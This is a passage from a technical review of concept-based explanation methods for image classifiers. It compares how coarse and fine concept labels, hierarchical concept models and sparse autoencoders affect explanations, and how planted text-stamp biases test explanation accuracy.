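People have to choose the concepts before they can record which pictures show them. The same patch on an ambulance's roof could be "vehicle", "light" or "blue light". This choice affects how strongly the concept is associated with a label and what a developer can do with the result.

### The same fish photographs at three levels

Balayn and colleagues tested the effect of this choice with SECA, their method of scoring annotated concepts by their association with the predicted labels (Cramér's V). They used the fish classifier with further training, the one that had picked up on backgrounds, and labelled the same photographs at three levels:

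- **Coarse:** everything that belongs to the animal gets the animal's name, and everything else is "background".
- **Medium:** the animal has parts, such as a lobster's claws, legs and antennae, and the background has broad categories, such as "nature" and "food".
- **Fine:** background items get their own names, such as "rice" or "tomato", and annotators divide parts further where they can.

| Level | Some of the highest-scoring concepts (V) |
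|---|---|
| Coarse | lobster (0.95), tench (0.92), lobster AND background (0.89), shark (0.83), green background (0.78) |
| Medium | tench body (0.89), lobster claw (0.85), blue water (0.75), beige human body part (0.63), food (0.46) |
| Fine | tench body (0.90), lobster claw (0.83), face (0.65), grass (0.58), trees (0.47), plate (0.35) |

The coarse result is correct but not very useful, because it mainly shows that photographs labelled "lobster" have lobsters in their highlighted areas. Balayn and colleagues also take the result as a sign that the classifier uses backgrounds. "Lobster AND background" is poor evidence for that, because it scores lower than "lobster" alone. "Green background" is better evidence, but a developer still couldn't tell what the green things are or whether relying on them is a problem.

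At the medium level, "lobster claw" is a reasonable concept for the classifier to use, while "blue water" and "human body part" point to a bias. These labels are enough to judge whether the classifier works as intended, but to fix it, a developer would need to know which photographs to add or remove. At the fine level, the face is the body part most associated with tench, and the shirt is the most associated piece of clothing. The developer could then look for photographs of tench without an angler, or crop the angler out.

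The fine label "face" scores about the same as the medium label "beige human body part", so the extra detail didn't reveal a stronger association, but it does narrow down what to change.

### Joining fine concepts with OR

Fine labels can make a classifier look worse than it is. At the medium level, each shark concept scored about 0.65 or lower while background concepts reached 0.74, which could suggest that the classifier recognises sharks mainly by their surroundings. When Balayn and colleagues joined the shark concepts with OR, the score rose to 0.83, the same as for the coarse concept "shark" and above the background concepts. They recommend collecting fine labels and using OR to get an overview. Coarse labels can't be divided later without going back to the photographs.

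A simple case shows why the score rises. Suppose there are three equally common labels, and annotators mark a concept only in photographs with one of those labels, in a share *p* of them. Then

V = √(2p / (3 − p))

A shark part that annotators mark in half of the shark photographs gets a V of 0.63. If the highlighted parts differ between photographs and 77% of photographs have at least one, the parts joined with OR get 0.83. Single parts may therefore score low only because the saliency maps highlighted a fin in one photograph and a head in another.

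Joining concepts that go with different labels has the opposite effect. If annotators mark water in 70% of the shark photographs, grass in 70% of the tench photographs and plates in 70% of the lobster photographs, and nowhere else, each concept gets a V of 0.78. But "water OR grass OR plate" occurs in 70% of the photographs under every label, so its V is 0. The coarse concept "background" merges concepts in this way, which is probably why the published list includes coloured backgrounds and pairs such as "lobster AND background", but not "background" alone.

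The researchers also tested three levels of detail in the colour labels: seven main colours, light and dark shades of them, and every colour name the annotators had typed. The level of detail made no important difference to interpreting the classifier. They suspect that people can easily name only a limited range of colours, so the finest labels added little. Software that reads the colours from the pixels might find differences between shades that annotators miss.

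### Necessary and sufficient concepts

V combines two questions that are worth separating. One is how many of the photographs with a label show the concept, and the other is how many of the photographs with the concept get the label. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, define a measure for each:

necessity = E[c(x) | h(x) = 1]

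sufficiency = E[h(x) | c(x) = 1]

Here c(x) is 1 if photograph x shows the concept and −1 if it doesn't, and h(x) is 1 if the classifier gives it the label and −1 if it doesn't. E is the average over the photographs that meet the condition after the bar. Both measures run from −1 to 1. Necessity is 1 if every photograph with the label shows the concept, 0 if half do and −1 if none do.

Suppose a collection has 200 photographs of animals from the cat family, 40 of them Persian cats, and a classifier labels them all correctly:

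| Concept | Predicted label | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat family | Persian cat | 1 | −0.6 |
| Persian cat | Cat family | −0.6 | 1 |

Every photograph labelled "Persian cat" shows a member of the cat family, but only a fifth of the cat-family photographs get that label. The coarse concept "cat family" is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the fine label "Persian cat". If the label is "cat family" instead, the fine concept "Persian cat" is sufficient but not necessary.

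Feng and colleagues checked this on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, which has 13 classes from the cat family. "Cat family" had high necessity for labels such as "Persian cat" and "cheetah", while the unrelated concept "wolf" had low necessity. When they counted any of the 13 labels as "cat family", the fine concepts had high sufficiency for it. This mostly confirms that the measures work as intended, since any network that recognises cats reasonably well would give similar results.

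A coarse concept is an OR of finer ones. For example, "cat family" is "Persian cat OR cheetah OR …". A fine concept is often an AND, as "orange cross" is "orange AND cross". Adding a concept with OR can never lower necessity, and adding one with AND can never raise it. Sufficiency often changes in the opposite direction, but it doesn't have to.

Requiring a fine concept to be present is a stronger condition than requiring a coarse one, but with NOT, the coarse concept gives the stronger condition. For example, "NOT cat family" rules out Persian cats, but "NOT Persian cat" doesn't rule out cheetahs. Similarly, a van with an orange light on its roof satisfies "NOT blue light" but not "NOT light".

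High necessity doesn't make a concept informative. In Soilis's vehicle data, annotators marked tyres about as often in ambulances as in vans, so the necessity of "tyre" is 0.28 for one label and 0.22 for the other. One has to compare the labels to see that tyres hardly distinguish them. The measures also describe only how often concepts and labels occur together. Calling a concept "necessary" therefore doesn't imply that removing it would change the label, whereas it does in the contrastive explanations of Canizales and colleagues.

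Feng and colleagues prove that an averaged version of TCAV approximates their necessity measure. The proof covers only the last layer, and only classifiers that accept pictures whose representations almost coincide with the direction for the class. If the relationship holds more widely, it would help explain why ACE gave tyres a score of 1.0.

Fine concepts can split a simple finding across several concepts, as happened in a practical use of the necessity measure. Many of the pictures that CLIP labelled "bottle" contained the concepts "head", "ear" and "torso". These presumably belong to people near the bottles, so the single concept "person" would have described the problem more clearly. To correct this and similar errors in ten classes, the researchers subtracted a tenth of the text embedding of each irrelevant concept from the embedding of the class name. This raised CLIP's F1 score from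 0.680 to 0.704.

### Letting the search choose the level

Formulas for neurons usually depend on whatever level of detail a dataset's annotators chose. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, remove this restriction by generating the labels automatically:

1. The user writes several lists of concepts, for example one of bird species, one of bird parts and one of coloured parts.
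2. An open-vocabulary segmentation model, which can look for anything that a user names, assigns every pixel the most likely concept from each list. A single pixel can be "blue bird" in one list, "bird's wing" in another and "blue bird's wing" in a third.
3. A beam search looks for the formula of up to three concepts that best overlaps with the neuron's active area. It can use all the lists together, so it picks the level that fits best, or only the lists that the user selects.

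The lists have to be separate because the model assigns each pixel one concept from each list. If "animal" and "cat" were in the same list, a pixel showing a cat could get only one of them, although both are correct.

Separate lists also make AND and NOT more useful, because only concepts from different lists can share a pixel. For example, "bird's wing AND NOT blue bird" excludes the wing pixels that belong to blue birds.

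To compare automatic with human labels, La Rosa and Gilpin explained the 512 neurons of a ResNet-18 scene classifier twice, using the same photographs and the same concept names. As in their earlier work with Capobianco, they divided each neuron's activations into five ranges:

| Activation range | Mean IoU, human labels | Mean IoU, automatic labels | Concepts shared by the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
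| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.079 | 56% |

The IoU values are nearly the same, and the researchers conclude that automatic labels don't noticeably reduce the quality of the explanations. But each IoU measures overlap with that version's own masks, so a high value doesn't show that the labels are right. The last column, a stricter test, shows that nearly half of the concepts differ in the highest range, which most studies of neurons focus on.

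Some differences are harmless, such as a neuron whose formula had "CD player" with human labels and "video player" with automatic ones. Others are errors, such as tanks that the segmentation model labelled as arcade machines. To measure how much was due to the level of detail, La Rosa and Gilpin used WordNet, a database that links words to more general ones, and checked which concepts occurred in the same pictures. They attribute differences in 12% of the concepts to the level of detail, as with "mountain" and "hill". Another 17% involved concepts that often occur together, and 19% involved concepts that rarely or never do. They think both versions do poorly in these cases because the list lacks a concept that fits the neuron.

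### Explaining a bird classifier

The method is most useful where nobody has outlined the relevant concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin applied it to a ResNet-50 that identifies bird species, using eight lists that covered species, colours, shapes, parts, patterns and ordinary scene objects. They compared it with a segmentation model that has a fixed vocabulary of everyday things, which often produced the one-word explanation "bird". These are the averages for the highest activations:

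| Labels | IoU | Share of the neuron's active area that the formula covers | Share of the formula's area where the neuron is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vocabulary | 0.029 | 67% | 3% |
| Lists at several levels | 0.077 | 19% | 13% |

The last two columns correspond to necessity and sufficiency, measured in pixels. The coarse concepts cover most of the area where a neuron is active, but the neuron is inactive in nearly all of the area they cover. The finer formulas miss more of the active area but are much more specific.

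For neuron 19, the researchers ran the search with all the lists together and then with lists from one level at a time. The formula from all the lists had the highest IoU, as expected, because the combined search covers every concept in the separate ones. The separate searches still showed useful detail. One found that the neuron responds to certain species and colours of bird, and the other that it responds to particular parts of birds. A formula limited to three concepts can't include all of these, so weaker concepts are left out even if they describe the neuron correctly.

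La Rosa and Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate explanations from 1 to 5, and kept the answers of 97. For the bird classifier, participants rated concepts from the multi-level lists as far more relevant to telling species apart than concepts from the fixed vocabulary (4.30 against 2.59). But their ratings of whether the concepts had the right level of detail were almost equal (3.27 and 3.22). Many accepted "bird" even where the visible areas showed only heads or wings. The researchers point out that people are reluctant to give the lowest score to a concept that is only slightly too general, and that a one-word explanation leaves little room for a score between the highest and the lowest. Readers may therefore not notice on their own that an explanation is too coarse.

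Users can also add concepts after seeing the first results. One neuron in the scene classifier seemed to respond to shop windows, but the list had no such concept, so the neuron's formula contained "trade name" instead. When the researchers added the missing concepts, the search included them and the IoU rose. The search leaves out added concepts that don't fit, but a user who tries many on the same photographs may eventually find one that fits by chance. Checking the final formula on other photographs can help detect this.

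An incomplete list of concepts causes errors because the segmentation model has to assign a concept to every pixel. The results were weaker with Pascal VOC, a dataset with labels for only 20 kinds of object. In the highest range, the mean IoU was 0.051 with automatic labels and 0.077 with human ones. A likely reason is that people left walls and sky unlabelled, while the model had to label them as one of the 20 objects. Adding "background" and "other" to each list helps with some models but not all.

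### What fine labels cost

Automatic labelling makes fine concepts easier to produce, but each extra list requires another pass over the photographs, and memory limits how many concepts a list can hold. The researchers estimate that repeating the bird experiment would take about eight days on one graphics card.

A more basic problem is that fine concepts are rarer, so their scores are less reliable. Suppose SECA has 100 photographs for each of three labels, and annotators mark "lemon" only with lobsters. By the formula above, they must mark it in about six lobster photographs for its V to reach 0.2, the cut-off that Balayn and colleagues use. Another sample of 100 lobster photographs could easily include three with lemons, or nine, which would give a V of 0.14 or 0.25, so chance could decide whether the concept appears in the results. For "lobster" itself, three photographs more or fewer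 would change a V of 0.95 by only about 0.02.

Annotators also disagree more about fine labels. In Balayn and colleagues' comparison of crowd workers with trained annotators, precision rose from 0.48 with fine labels to 0.53 with medium and 0.57 with coarse ones. One reason is that some workers wrote "boy head", "man head" or "woman head" where the trained annotators wrote "human head", and the automatic grouping then split the heads into two concepts, one of which looked irrelevant.

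However, the average error in V was about the same with medium labels as with fine ones, and rose to 0.40 with coarse ones. The researchers had merged only the trained annotators' concepts, so they were comparing whole animals with the workers' separate parts, which had lower scores. A fair comparison requires both sets of labels to have the same level of detail.

Some photographs don't show fine details. Many concept bottleneck models for birds apply the same list of attributes to every photograph of a species. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compares these lists with the labels people gave individual photographs. Agreement was much lower for details such as tail shape than for overall colour or size, largely because the detail often wasn't visible. A model trained on the species lists is trained to predict a forked tail even when a branch hides it,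 which makes it more likely to infer the tail shape from the species.

Such errors can greatly reduce accuracy. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), adding 10% noise to the training labels for the birds lowered accuracy by 16.6%, and 30% noise lowered it by 51%. Wrong concept labels, rather than wrong species labels, caused nearly all of the loss. In a collection of animals that are easier to tell apart, 30% noise lowered accuracy by only 9.4%. The difference may arise because similar bird species differ in only a few attributes. If a tenth of a bird's 112 attributes are mislabeled, the resulting errors, about 11, could outnumber the attributes that separate two species.

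Because of these costs, some researchers collect only coarse labels and use algorithms to discover the finer concepts within them.

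## Splitting coarse concepts into finer ones

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) extracts concepts directly from a classifier's activations, so it needs no concept labels. If people can't make sense of a concept, the method looks for its sub-concepts in an earlier layer.

### Factorising activations into concepts

To explain a class such as "parachute", the researchers collect photographs that the classifier labels "parachute", including those it labels wrongly. They cut random crops from these photographs, enlarge them and run them through the network up to a late layer. The layer's activations for each crop form one row of a table A, with one column per neuron. The method requires a layer whose activations are never negative, so A has no negative entries.

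Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates this table as a product of two smaller ones:

A ≈ U Wᵀ

W contains the concept vectors (25 in these experiments), and U gives the amount of each concept in each crop. The algorithm minimizes the squared error while keeping all entries of U and W non-negative.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the concept vectors are (2, 0, 1) for "orange" and (0, 1, 1) for "cross". A crop of an orange cross with activations (2, 1, 2) is then exactly one part "orange" and one part "cross", but ACE would have to put it in a single cluster. However, concepts in *CRAFT* can only add to the activations. A missing concept has an amount of zero, so *CRAFT* can't represent a missing concept that lowers a neuron's activation.

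To measure a concept's importance, Fel and colleagues multiply the amount of each concept by random numbers between 0 and 1 and record how the class score varies. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of this variance that remains, on average, when all the other concepts stay fixed, so it includes the concept's interactions with them.

If the score is stripe + light, each concept has an index of 0.5. If it is stripe × light, which behaves like AND, each has an index of 4/7, or about 0.57. Indices that sum to more than 1 therefore indicate an interaction. But 1 − (1 − stripe)(1 − light), which behaves like OR, also gives each concept an index of 4/7, so the indices don't show which operator the classifier uses.

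In one example, a network gave the label "shovel" to a photograph of an astronaut on the moon. The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants. People often wear ski pants when they shovel snow.

### Looking for sub-concepts in an earlier layer

A classifier has to bring pictures of the same class together so that its last layer can separate the classes. Late layers may therefore blend several concepts into one. To split such a concept, Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops where it is most present and factorise their activations at an earlier layer. The user decides which concepts to split and when to stop.

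The 10% cut-off is the same for every concept. If only 2% of the crops show a parachute's cords, at least four fifths of the selected crops will show something else, so the "sub-concepts" of the cords may include sky or trees.

The researchers tested the splitting step with 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people. In one task, participants saw five crops from the same class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept. In the other, they saw a crop that belonged to both a parent concept and its sub-concept, and chose which of the two it fitted better.

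| Result | Experts | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| Found the odd crop among concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Found the odd crop among sub-concepts | 74.8% | 67.0% |
| Preferred the sub-concept to its parent | 76.1% | 75.0% |

The improvement in the odd-one-out task was not statistically significant for the experts (p = 0.18) and only just significant for the others (p = 0.043). The gains were similar in size, so the results don't show that experts benefit less, but the evidence for any benefit is weak.

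The preference for sub-concepts is much clearer, with p below 0.001 in both groups. But a sub-concept is a selection of similar crops from its parent, and people would probably prefer almost any tighter selection. The result shows that sub-concepts are more uniform than their parents, but not that the classifier uses the finer distinction.

A separate experiment tested whether *CRAFT*'s explanations helped people predict a classifier's labels for new pictures. Average accuracy was 94% with explanations and 62% without for huskies and wolves, 86% and 75% for leaves, and 52% and 60% for two species of fox. This experiment did not compare concepts with sub-concepts.

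### Finding sub-concepts inside a labelled concept

Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, start from coarse labels such as "contains vegetables". They first train a concept embedding model, a kind of bottleneck model that represents each concept with a vector instead of a single number. It learns one vector for the concept's presence, c⁺, and one for its absence, c⁻, and mixes them according to the probability *p* that the concept is present:

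c = p c⁺ + (1 − p) c⁻

Both vectors depend on the picture, and each contains 16 numbers. The vector for "contains vegetables" can therefore differ between onions and carrots, even though the labels don't distinguish them. In a soft bottleneck model, such extra information can cause leakage. Hill and colleagues designed Concept Splitting to turn this information into concepts that people can inspect.

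The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list called a dictionary. This dictionary has 12,288 directions, or features, and about 32 are active for a typical vector. Each feature is a candidate sub-concept, and the pictures that activate it receive its label.

Hill and colleagues train one autoencoder on the pictures in which the model predicts vegetables and another on the rest. They use the second to look for sub-concepts of the absence of vegetables. In a test with handwritten digits from 0 to 6, one of the coarse concepts was "the first digit is greater than 3". Its absence has four natural sub-concepts, because the digit must then be 0, 1, 2 or 3. "NOT light" is harder to split, because there is no short list of what a vehicle could have instead of a light.

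The researchers then train a new model, called a hierarchical concept embedding model, with labels at both levels. It estimates the probability of a coarse concept from its most likely sub-concepts:

p = ½ (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)

Here p⁺ is the highest probability among the sub-concepts of the concept's presence, and p⁻ is the highest among those of its absence. If "onion" has a probability of 0.9 and the most likely sub-concept of "no vegetables" has 0.2, the probability of vegetables is 0.85.

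This formula assumes that the list of sub-concepts is complete. Suppose the only vegetable in a picture is a courgette, and no sub-concept covers courgettes. If the model correctly gives every other vegetable a probability of 0, the probability of "contains vegetables" can't exceed 0.5.

### Correcting the model at either level

A user can correct a coarse concept by telling the model to use its "present" or "absent" vector. The user can also set a sub-concept's probability to 0 if the model detected it wrongly, or to 1 if the model missed it. Setting it to 1 makes the model mark the parent concept as present too.

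However, confirming one sub-concept sets all the others under the same parent to 0. If a user confirms the onion in a picture of onions and carrots, this removes the carrot. The rule works for digits, where only one value can be right, but not for ingredients that occur together.

Hill and colleagues tested the model on six datasets. For the sub-concepts, they report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random picture with the concept gets a higher score than a random picture without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The control had the same structure but no sub-concept labels.

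| Dataset | Sub-concept AUC: Concept Splitting / control | Class accuracy: hierarchical / concept embedding model / ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of digits | 0.93 / 0.86 | 92% / 92% / 94% |
| Coloured shapes | 0.93 / 0.88 | 87% / 89% / 89% |
| Birds | 0.85 / 0.81 | 74% / 76% / 80% |
| Animals | 0.88 / 0.73 | 98% / 98% / 98% |
| Computer-generated kitchens | 0.88 / 0.75 | 65% / 66% / 67% |
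| ImageNet | not measured | 78% / 79% / 77% |

The AUC values cover only features that had a match above 0.7 with a concept the researchers had withheld from the training labels. The scores therefore measure how well the method recovers known concepts when it finds them, but not how many of the features it discovers are meaningful.

Arranging the concepts in levels didn't improve class accuracy. For birds, a flat concept embedding model, which received the coarse and discovered concepts side by side, reached 79%, compared with 74% for the hierarchical model. For birds and kitchens, though, correcting sub-concepts raised accuracy more in the hierarchical model than in the flat one. Corrections to some other sub-concepts had no effect or slightly lowered accuracy.

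ImageNet has no labels for sub-concepts, so the researchers used CLIP to name the discovered ones and asked 20 people whether these were examples of their parent concepts. 67.9% of the answers were positive, compared with 4.0% for random words. The 67.9% includes 7.3% of answers that the two were the same thing, in which case the method hadn't split the concept.

Participants who saw a picture with a sub-concept's label said in 54.8% of answers that the picture showed it, compared with 0.9% for random pictures. The sub-concepts are clearly better than chance, but 38.7% of the answers were "no". The study can't be used to distinguish bad sub-concepts from good ones with bad labels.

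### Levels of classes and levels of image regions

*Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, by Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026), arranges the classes in a hierarchy instead. GPT-4 groups the 1,000 ImageNet classes into 61 broader ones, such as "dog", and lists typical features for the classes at both levels. The model then uses one set of concepts to predict "dog" and a separate set to predict "Tibetan mastiff".

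One training penalty encourages the sets of coarse and fine concepts to rely on the same parts of the picture, and another discourages contradictory labels such as "cat" and "golden retriever", but nothing links a particular coarse concept to a particular fine one.

The earlier Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Model, which Panousis, Ienco and Marcos published in 2024, uses the size of the image region. It looks for some concepts in the whole picture and others in small patches, but both sets predict the same classes. The word "hierarchy" therefore means something different in each model:

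| Model | Coarse level | Fine level | How the model gets the fine level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical concept embedding model | vegetables | onions | An autoencoder splits the concept |
| Hierarchical label-free model | features of dogs | features of Tibetan mastiffs | GPT-4 lists features for each class |
| Coarse-to-fine model | whole picture | patches | The model divides the picture |

With the same type of underlying network, the hierarchical label-free model reached 79.4% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 78.5% for the coarse-to-fine model's patch level. With an older network, the hierarchical model reached 75.5% and a flat label-free model reached 72.0%. Giving the flat model as many concepts as the hierarchical one raised its accuracy only to 72.1%. Without the two penalties, the hierarchical model also reached only 72.0%, so the improvement seems to come from training the levels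 to agree, not from having two lists of concepts.

Even so, the coarse and fine labels often conflict. In ImageNet, the fine label belonged to the predicted coarse class for 84.4% of the pictures, so a user would get explanations for two incompatible labels on roughly one picture in six.

The coarse classifier is also less accurate than it needs to be. Its accuracy was 81.5%, but the fine label fell within the correct coarse class for 87.8% of the pictures. Looking up the fine label's coarse class would give a better coarse prediction, but it would no longer come with its own list of coarse concepts.

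Xie and colleagues asked 50 people to rate explanations for 35 pictures on a scale of 1 to 5. The hierarchical model scored 3.39 for helping them understand the classification and 3.38 for accuracy, while the flat model scored 2.85 and 2.84. The raters couldn't see what either network had computed, so the accuracy rating measures how convincing the explanations looked.

### Tracing fine concepts into coarse ones

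Sub-concepts could also be steps in a computation, such as when a network combines strokes into shapes and shapes into digits. *ConceptFlow*, by Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025), looks for such steps. The researchers chose the concepts and their levels, so the method finds connections between levels but not the levels themselves.

The paper trains two small convolutional networks. One classifies handwritten digits as even or odd, with 21 concepts at three levels: strokes, local shapes and digits. The other classifies animals as carnivores or herbivores, with 49 concepts at four levels, from colours to species.

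The method first estimates which concepts each filter emphasises. It creates an image of the patterns the filter captures, blends that image with the input picture and runs the result through the network. An additional module then scores each concept. After repeating this for many pictures, the method compares filters in neighbouring layers. If one concept's score at the first filter rises and falls with another concept's score at the second, the method records a pathway between them.

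For the digit 7, "vertical stroke" and "curve" led to "cornered shape", which led to "digit 7". For seals, colour and fur led to body parts such as tails, then to physical traits and finally to "seal".

The method measures these relationships with rank correlations and ignores their sign. A pathway can therefore mean that two concepts rise together or that one falls when the other rises, so the method can't distinguish a supporting concept from an inhibiting one. Two concepts may also correlate just because the same pictures show both.

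To test whether the pathways matter, Mu and colleagues removed the connections between filters that had a pathway. In the digit network, removing about 30% of the connections this way reduced accuracy from 99.6% to about 50%, the level of guessing. Removing nearly 95% of the connections without a pathway still left accuracy at around 60%. The connections with pathways are clearly important, but showing that the named concepts explain why would require a control with meaningless concepts.

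Removing pathways from the animal network lowered its accuracy to 40%. The researchers call this worse than guessing and take it as a sign that they had disrupted the network's semantic structure. However, the two classes are split about 60 to 40, so a damaged network that gave every animal the less common label would also get about 40%.

### What happens when the dictionary grows

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders to look for levels of detail across a whole vision model as well as within one labelled concept. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. For each feature, they listed the ImageNet classes that activated it and found the smallest WordNet category that contained them all. The feature's coverage is the share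 of that category's classes that activate it.

At layer 24, most features responded to a single class or to many dissimilar ones. One exception responded to seven bird species, but its coverage was only 0.119 because ImageNet has many more birds. At layer 36, 90 features each responded to several classes and covered a whole category, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments. So in this model, coarse categories become clearer in later layers, although the paper's discussion says that early layers match the hierarchy better. Full coverage is also easier for small categories such as "whales", which contains only orcas and grey whales.

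The level of detail an autoencoder finds depends on the size of its dictionary. When more features are available, a broad feature can split into several narrow ones. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which each narrow feature covers some of the inputs and together they contribute exactly what the broad one did. The autoencoder then reconstructs the activations equally well at either level, so reconstruction quality can't show which level is right.

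A broad feature can also survive with gaps, a problem called absorption. Suppose a network represents "dog" and "Dalmatian" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and a Dalmatian has both. Training penalises the autoencoder for the total activation of its features:

| Features in the dictionary | Active for a Dalmatian | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" and "Dalmatian" separately | both, at 1 | 2 |
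| "dog", and "dog + Dalmatian" combined | the combined feature, at √2 | 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favors it. Its "dog" feature is active for every dog except Dalmatians, so a formula describing it would be "dog AND NOT Dalmatian". The NOT comes from the autoencoder's penalty. The network still represents Dalmatians as dogs, so a reader would be wrong to conclude from the formula that Dalmatians inhibit its response to dogs.

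Direct measurements of these problems come mostly from language models. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) tests how models represent the first letter of a word and reports average absorption rates that rise with dictionary size, up to about 0.35. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" feature that splits into commas, periods and question marks, leaving no feature for punctuation in general, which may be the category the model uses.

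*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) measured how similar the pictures that activate a feature are to one another. In one layer of CLIP, the best original neuron scored 0.01. The best autoencoder feature scored 0.66 with a dictionary as large as the layer and 1.00 with one 64 times larger. Part of the increase arises because a larger dictionary offers more chances of a high score. The measure also favours narrow features, because close-ups of koalas resemble one another more than pictures of animals in general do. The score can therefore rise even if coarse features are lost.

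Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, try to keep the coarse features by nesting small dictionaries inside larger ones. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activations on its own, so it can't rely on separate features for individual breeds to represent dogs. In language models, this reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly worse.

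Researchers have since applied the idea to vision. *CFM* (2026) arranges 8,192 visual concepts in six nested groups, the smallest of which has about 65. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) varies the number of active features instead of the size of the dictionary. A few active features capture coarse concepts, and allowing more adds detail. Both designs still require someone to choose the number and size of the levels.

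### Concepts that don't form a tree

In a tree, every concept has exactly one parent. This works for species, but "white" can belong to a wing, a van or a plate. Hill and colleagues' bird dataset therefore repeats the colours under different parents. The model starts with coarse concepts such as "the wing has a light colour" and "the breast has a light colour", and tests for white separately under each. If the classifier relies on white anywhere on the bird, the explanation splits that reliance across several sub-concepts, and a user would have to join them with OR to see it as a whole.

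Parts can have several parents too. In the animal dataset, the researchers put claws under "weapons" with horns and tusks, and paws under "distal limb", although claws are also part of a paw.

*CRAFT* has a similar problem. In a single factorisation, an orange cross and an orange stripe can share the concept "orange". But if a user splits "cross" and "stripe" separately, each gets its own version of "orange", and the method doesn't connect the two.

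Measuring features against the WordNet tree can also make useful ones look incoherent. A feature for "white" would respond to polar bears, wedding dresses and refrigerators, so its coverage would be very low. Some of the layer-24 features that responded to many dissimilar classes could represent colours or textures, which Olson and colleagues' measure can't detect.

*ConceptFlow* doesn't require concepts to form a tree, since a stroke can lead to several digits. In the digit network, the most common kind of pathway between two filters linked fine concepts to coarse ones and coarse concepts to fine ones. The researchers interpret this as communication in both directions. But information passes only from earlier to later layers, so a link from coarse to fine means that a coarse concept's score in one layer correlates with a fine concept's score in the next. Such links are still evidence against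 a simple progression from strokes to shapes to digits.

A sub-concept may also have no name, because a group of similar activations could reflect a camera angle, a kind of lighting or a mixture of properties that no word describes. Hill and colleagues' naming procedure for ImageNet picks the best of 20,000 common words, so it returns a word even if none fits. Their method can also show the training pictures that activate a sub-concept most strongly, so a user can judge whether the name is right.

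## Testing whether an explanation is right

Anyone can check a classifier's label by looking at the photograph, but nobody has a similar record of what the classifier relied on. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which deals with saliency maps, explains that checking whether an explanation stays within the object's outline fails for real photographs because the network may also use the background. For a photograph of a bird, this check could reject a correct explanation that lists branches or sky and accept a false one that lists only the beak.

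Researchers therefore create situations in which they know part of the answer, or they test what an explanation implies about new pictures.

### Text stamps that give away the label

Balayn and colleagues planted biases in their photographs of male and female pedestrians. They stamped text on the photographs so that the text gave away the label, trained networks on them and ran SECA. The last column lists some of SECA's results in order of rank, with Cramér's V in brackets:

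| Dataset | Text on female photographs | Text on male photographs | SECA's results (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | date | date and time | hour, NOT hour, minute, NOT minute (0.93 each); hour AND minute (0.90); day AND minute (0.47); day (0.24) |
| Colour | white date | yellow date | yellow year (0.96); yellow (0.94); white (0.83) |
| Date and city | date, or date, time and city | date and time, or date and city | NOT city AND NOT minute (0.50); NOT city AND NOT hour (0.49); city AND NOT hour (0.46); city AND hour (0.45) |
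| Coloured date | white date, or yellow date and time | yellow date, or white date and time | yellow hour, yellow minute (0.60 each); white minute (0.53); white hour (0.52); yellow day AND yellow year (0.37) |

In each of the first two datasets, a single concept is enough to identify the label, and SECA ranked that concept first. The NOT results for the dates are only the inverse of the results without NOT.

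The city dataset is a better test of combinations. Neither the city nor the time alone indicates the label, but a city without a time means "male" and a city with a time means "female". Each correct pair occurs in about half the photographs with one label and in none with the other. If the stamps are equally common, V can be at most 0.58, so the scores of 0.45 to 0.50 are close to the maximum. SECA's usual search tends to miss such pairs. SECA may have found these because of small imbalances in the sample or because it tested every pair.

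SECA found the pieces of the planted rule but not the whole rule, because its automatic search doesn't join pairs with OR. The formula "(NOT city AND NOT hour) OR (city AND hour)" would have scored close to 1 for "female", but a reader has to put it together from the list.

No weighted sum of single concepts can express the pattern in the coloured dates. SECA found the pattern because its table has columns that combine a thing with its colour, such as "yellow hour".

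Known stamps also reveal SECA's errors. Every photograph in the date dataset shows a day, so "day" should score 0, but it scored 0.24. "Day AND minute" should score about as high as "minute" but scored only half as high. This would happen if annotators marked both in roughly 36% of the stamps with a time. The saliency maps probably highlighted the time and often skipped the date next to it. In the city dataset, "coat" scored 0.19 because coats lie close to the text. Balayn and colleagues report that such doubtful concepts always scored below 0.2, their cut-off.

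The paper also contradicts itself about which photographs have the time on them. In its description of the date dataset, the time appears on the male photographs, but its results link "hour" to "female". The published scores don't show which is correct.

### Pedestrians seen from the front and from behind

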